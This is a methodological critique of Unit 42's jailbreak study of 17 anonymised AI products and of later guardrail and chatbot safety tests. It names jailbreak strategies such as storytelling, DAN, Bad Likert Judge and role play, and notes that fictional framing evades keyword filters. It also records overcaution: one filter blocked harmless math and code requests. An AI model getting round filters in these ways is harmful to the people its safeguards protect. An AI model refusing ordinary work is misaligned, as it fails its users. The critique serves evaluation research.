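Unit 42 anonymised all 17 products to avoid giving false impressions of particular providers, so readers can't rank them by name. It also gives no success rate for any single product. Unit 42 reports that it jailbroke every product, that most were vulnerable to several strategies, and that only App14 leaked training data. App14 may have resisted requests for harmful content better than the others, so it is not necessarily the weakest product.

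Unit 42 could have published rates for each product without naming any. Every product received 1,000 attempts at harmful content (8 strategies × 5 goals × 25), enough to estimate its overall rate to within about 3 percentage points, or about 7 if the five replays of a prompt count as one attempt. Without those rates, someone choosing a product can't tell whether a pooled figure such as 54.6% for multi-turn malware means that every product failed about half the time, or that half of them failed almost always and the rest hardly ever.

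### What a tick in the results table means

If one success is enough for a tick in Unit 42's results table, each product had 150 single-turn and 50 multi-turn chances to earn one for each goal. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a single-turn tick (150 attempts) | Chance of a multi-turn tick (50 attempts) |
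|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 5% |
| 1% | 78% | 40% |
| 5% | more than 99.9% | 92% |

A product that resists 99 attempts in 100 would therefore probably get a tick for single-turn strategies and a cross for multi-turn ones. It would look more vulnerable to single-turn attacks only because Unit 42 made three times as many of them. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If all five replays of a prompt had the same result, there would be only 30 independent single-turn attempts and 10 multi-turn ones, and the figures in the 1% row would fall to 26% and 10%.

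The same arithmetic applies to the finding that every product was vulnerable. Across 1,000 attempts at harmful content, a product with a 1% failure rate would almost certainly fail at least once. Even if replaying a prompt adds no further chance of failure, the probability is about 87%.

The published percentages show that many products did much worse than that. Storytelling produced malware in 73.9% of 425 attempts, or about 314 times. Each product can account for at most 25 of those successes, so at least 13 products must have produced malware. On the goal where storytelling was least successful, the same calculation gives at least nine products. So at most four products resisted every single-turn request for malware, and for each other kind of harmful content, at most eight did. For data leakage, the marks must be crosses for all 17 products on personal data and for 16 on training data.

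Unit 42 adds that it could not test every product and that its study targets edge cases, which may not reflect typical use. Its rates come from deliberate attacks, so they do not measure how often ordinary users meet harmful content. The study also did not test Unit 42's stated belief that most AI models are safe when people operate them responsibly, though that may be true.

### Comparing success rates

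Even a full list of attack success rates for each product would need careful reading. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions that together make a comparison of such rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the estimates must be accurate.

Researchers often break the first condition by counting successes differently. In one published comparison, a jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first score was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. To show how much repetition matters, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with its word choice set to be unusually random. They got at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak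 methods on the same model, and the best scored 88%, with a slightly different judge.

Tests of deployed products can mislead in the same way. Promptfoo's *Black-Box System Prompt Leakage in Real-World LLM Applications* summarises a study in which 1,064 of 1,200 applications, or 89%, leaked content from their system prompts. Unit 42's best strategy for leaking system prompts had a success rate of 9.9%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the first is a share of applications and the second a share of attempts.

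Within Unit 42's own study, the first condition causes less trouble, because every product faced the same strategies and the same number of attempts. The second depends on the people who judged the responses. If a judge recognises a share r of the real successes and mistakes a share f of the failures for successes, the expected result is:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, r is 90% and f is 30%, while on the second, r is 76% and f is 16%. The measured rates differ because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system.

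Human judges can make such mistakes too. For instance, a chatbot might give a useless recipe as a tidy list that looks more convincing than the same recipe in a writing tool's vivid prose. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system. Unit 42 reports no accuracy for its human judges, so even if it had published small differences between products, they would have meant little.

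### Did the products add protection?

Unit 42 had expected products to add robust safety measures to their base models, and it contrasts this expectation with its finding that all 17 products were vulnerable. But a product can add a lot of protection and still fail sometimes. To measure how much protection the products added, Unit 42 would have had to run the same tests on the base models, which it did not do. This would have been difficult from outside, because a visitor to a website cannot turn off the operator's filters.

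In Unit 42's earlier study, Bad Likert Judge produced harmful content about 75% of the time on six models without content filters, compared with 45.9% on the 17 products. By the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues, this 29-point gap does not measure what the products added. The products' own safeguards might have stopped many of the attacks, but the products might equally have run on stronger models, since the success rate on one of the six was only 32%. The two studies also used different requests, and a language model judged the responses in the earlier study while people judged them in the later one.

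The study also lacks a baseline of harmful requests sent without a jailbreak. Unit 42 included one when it tested its Deceptive Delight technique on eight models with their content filters off. Plain requests succeeded 5.8% of the time and the technique 64.6%, so Unit 42 could attribute most of the successes to the technique. In the product study, some of storytelling's successes may have come from requests that the products would have answered anyway. DAN's success rate of under 10% suggests that the products refused most plain requests. This is weak evidence, because a product might refuse a DAN prompt for its familiar wording but answer the same request sent plainly.

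A baseline also helps check whether the requests are harmful. In Chu and colleagues' study, plain requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

Unit 42 also did not report sending the products any harmless requests, so a product that refused everything would have scored perfectly in its table despite being useless. Newer evaluations try to account for this. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on how well they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

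### What filters added on three platforms

Unit 42 soon made a comparison much closer to the missing one. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested three major cloud platforms, also anonymised, on which companies build their own AI applications. All three ran the same language model, so any difference between them came from their filters, which the testers set to the strictest level. The testers finished their work before 10 March 2025.

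Unit 42 used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 single-turn jailbreak prompts. The jailbreaks came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and human reviewers had judged all of them successful in earlier tests. Unit 42 switched off the input filters, which check prompts, when it tested the output filters, which check responses, so the results show what the model and the output filter each stopped.

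| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter (of 1,000) | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter (of 123) | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| *With the input filter off:* | | | |
| Jailbreaks refused by the model | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Harmful responses blocked by the output filter | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Harmful responses that reached the user | 5 | 1 | 6 |

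The model's own training stopped 89% of the jailbreaks. Output filters then reduced the share that succeeded from 11.4% to 4.1%, 0.8% and 4.9% on three platforms, which is direct evidence that safeguards added around a model can help. The best and worst platforms differ by only five prompts, too few to rank the filters with confidence.

The input filters differed far more. Platform 3 blocked 93% of the jailbreaks but also 13.1% of the harmless prompts, including 95 math questions and 25 requests to review code. Platform 2 blocked almost as many jailbreaks but only six harmless prompts, so a strict filter doesn't have to inconvenience ordinary users as much. With the input filters on, no harmful content reached the user on Platforms 2 and 3, while five jailbreaks still worked on Platform 1.

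Most of the jailbreaks that got past the input filters, 59 of the 71 that Unit 42 classified, used role play, which also worked well on the 17 products. (Unit 42 classified 51 misses for Platform 1, although blocking 65 of 123 prompts would leave 58.) Unit 42 suggests that the filters relied on key words and explicit phrases, which a fictional setting can avoid. According to its article on Deceptive Delight, filters also miss things because they have to work quickly, which makes them much less capable than the models they protect.

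These results do not apply directly to the consumer products. The jailbreaks were public, so the model's developer may have trained it to refuse them, and each used only one message. Unit 42 also used settings that an operator might find too strict for paying customers. It does not say which of the 17 products used separate filters, or how strict those filters were.

Companies seem to have room for improvement. FAR.AI launched its security leaderboard in July 2026 with a minimum standard for safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard includes only defences that AI developers already run in production, so a company with weaker safeguards could adopt measures its competitors have shown to be practical.

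### Unit 42's advice

Unit 42 advises operators to filter both prompts and responses, to use several types of filter for different threats, and to choose the strongest settings. It supports this advice with its own finding that strong filtering reduces attack success rates by an average of 89.2 percentage points.

The reported average reduction of 89.2 percentage points comes from the six models in the Bad Likert Judge study, not from the 17 products, and it cannot be correct as written, because the highest average success rate for any of the six models without filters was 87.6%. Unit 42 probably meant a relative reduction of 89.2%, which would bring an average of about 75% down to about 8%. That is still a large effect, but the study does not report how many harmless requests the same filters blocked. Platform 3's results show why the advice to use maximum settings needs such a count.

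Unit 42 acknowledges that determined attackers may get around filters, so it also suggests that organisations monitor when and how their employees use language models, especially services the employer has not authorised. This may be sensible, but the study offers little evidence for it. The tests measured what a determined user could get out of a product, not what employees do with such products or whether monitoring prevents harm.

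Palo Alto Networks sells the protection that Unit 42 recommends. Right after recommending monitoring, Unit 42 writes that the company's products can help "shut down risks from the use of public GenAI apps", and it also promotes its own AI security assessment. It does name filters from other companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it matters more than usual because the tested products are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the results. It is also a reason for caution about the advice on monitoring, which has the least support in the data and is tied most directly to the company's own products.

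### Later tests of deployed chatbots

Other testers have since published results that name the products. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN reported on ten popular chatbots. The testers created accounts as 13-year-old boys and asked for help with violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. This method is closer to the plain-request test that Unit 42 left out than to a jailbreak.

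Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, while only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* gives a total of more than 700 responses, or roughly 70 per chatbot if the testers divided them evenly. The gap between Perplexity and Meta AI would then be about two responses, which means little, but the gap between those two and Claude is far too large to be chance.

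Perplexity and Claude may both have been in Unit 42's sample, since they were near the top of the ranking it probably used. If products differed as much in 2024, Unit 42's averages would hide those differences, which matter most to users.

GAO's covert tests went further because the testers tried to get past the safeguards. GAO randomly assigned each of four platforms to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced feasible plans in under 12 hours. GAO identified the platforms only as A to D, so readers can't match the results to companies' products. Even with names, platforms that faced different scenarios would be hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of adversarial testing as an "existence proof", which can show that a safeguard fails but not how often.
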